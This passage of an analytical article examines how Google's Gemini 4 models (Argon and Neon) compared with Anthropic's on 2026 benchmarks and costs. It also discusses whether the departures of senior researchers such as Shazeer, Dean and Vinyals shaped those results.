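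Neon is much cheaper than the model in first place. It averaged $6.44 and about 21 minutes per task on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes for Anthropic's model at its highest setting. A business with thousands of routine tasks might reasonably choose Neon and accept the four-point difference, but a scientist with one very hard problem probably would not.

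Google also caught up with Anthropic on the ranking of coding agents. Neon scored 59, and the two Claude models that the firm compared it with, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each scored 58. The October and November scores aren't comparable, because the firm's figures for the older models dropped in between. Carbon fell from 59 to 55, and Opus 5.5 fell to 58. If Albergotti was right that Google was six months behind in August, it had closed most of the gap with Anthropic in about three and a half months, at least on this measure.

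Other tests rank the models differently. Google said in October that Argon was first on the Vals Index, which covers finance, law, tax and coding, but that same month Argon was only sixth on Artificial Analysis's new index. A company can nearly always find a ranking it leads, so Google's large gains on tests where it used to do badly are more telling.

Google did not fade as quickly as pessimists expected that summer. Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer, wrote on X in August that "it's so over" for the company, in a post that Axios quotes. In July, Kan and colleagues thought it quite possible that Meta would pass Google within six months. Four months later, Google had the third-best model on the index, and Meta was not ahead.

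### Computing power and help from AI

Some of the improvement may have had little to do with individual researchers. Albergotti wrote in August that Alphabet's capital spending was at a record high, and Huxiu put the third-quarter figure at $51.4 billion. Much of that presumably pays for AI computing power, though the newest chips may have arrived too late for Argon.

If computing power explains most of Argon's gain, losing a few researchers should matter less than losing access to chips. But someone still has to decide how to use the chips, as Meta's trouble with Behemoth showed. Google may also have gained from moving scientists from other projects to Gemini over the previous year. A lab with many researchers can do that when its main product is in trouble, which would support Hassabis's argument.

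Argon may have helped Google build the models that followed it. Google's engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code when they used it, and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon*. The Chrome team used it to finish months of code reorganization in weeks. But writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making better models faster.

In the August note that Google published, Pichai counted the previous week's advances in robotics among the lab's "field-defining breakthroughs". That fits what Hassabis said about breadth, but it helps little in judging the effect of the departures, because none of the nine researchers was known mainly for work on robots.

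### Whose work was Gemini 4?

Researchers usually start on a frontier model long before anyone outside hears of it. They test changes to its design and training data on small models and keep the changes that seem to work. Then they pretrain the large model, which can take months, and post-train it to reason, write code and use tools. Finally, they test it and fix the problems they find. A researcher who leaves during this final testing has already influenced all the earlier stages.

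Google said in late July that its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" was under way for the next generation of models, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). The statement came about a month after Shazeer and Jumper announced their exits and two weeks before Dean and Vinyals did. The four had therefore been at Google for most or all of the early experiments, during which a lab makes the decisions that are hardest to reverse. Alexander Pritzel, who worked on pretraining, was also there until at least late June.

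Argon may not have come from that run. Google announced Argon only about ten weeks later, which is a short time to finish a very large pretraining run, post-train the model and test it. The lab may have worked unusually fast, but if Argon came from an earlier run, the people who left had even more to do with it.

Shazeer's job was to improve Gemini's reasoning, which labs do mostly in the later stages of training, known as post-training. Argon came out 15 weeks after he announced his move and Neon 22 weeks after, so other people must have done much of that work on these models. They did it well enough to keep Google in the top three. This is evidence that the remaining staff can finish a frontier model without him, though they could still use methods he developed before he left.

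The same delay makes it hard to give the new leadership much credit. Google was already training its next models when Kavukcuoglu took over, and Hassabis wrote in his August note that Gemini 4 was making great progress. The executive who expected the change to speed things up may be right, but Argon arrived too soon to prove it. If Kavukcuoglu had already been running Gemini for a year, as Albergotti's sources suggest, he deserves more credit, but also a share of the blame for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

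Even a serious loss would have been hard to detect by November. Google's best large model gained 23 points on the old index in a little over seven months, or about three points a month. If the departures had slowed that progress by a tenth from the day Shazeer announced his move, Argon would have scored about one point lower. Artificial Analysis changed Argon's score by three points just by revising its tests. After a year, however, the same slowdown would lower Google's score by about four points, which was the gap between Neon and Fable 5.2 in November.

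Rankings also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved ahead of Carbon in November, five months after Shazeer and Jumper announced that they were leaving Google to join them. Either man might have helped, but there is no public evidence that he did. Both companies were already strong, and Jumper may have had to wait out a non-compete clause before starting work.

The departures may have their greatest effect on future ideas. Gemini 3 came out in November 2025 and Argon a little over ten months later. If Google keeps to that schedule, the next generation will arrive around August 2027, and it will be the first whose early experiments were mostly done without Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals. It will also include work by people who joined after they left, such as Barret Zoph, who arrived only five weeks before Google announced Argon.
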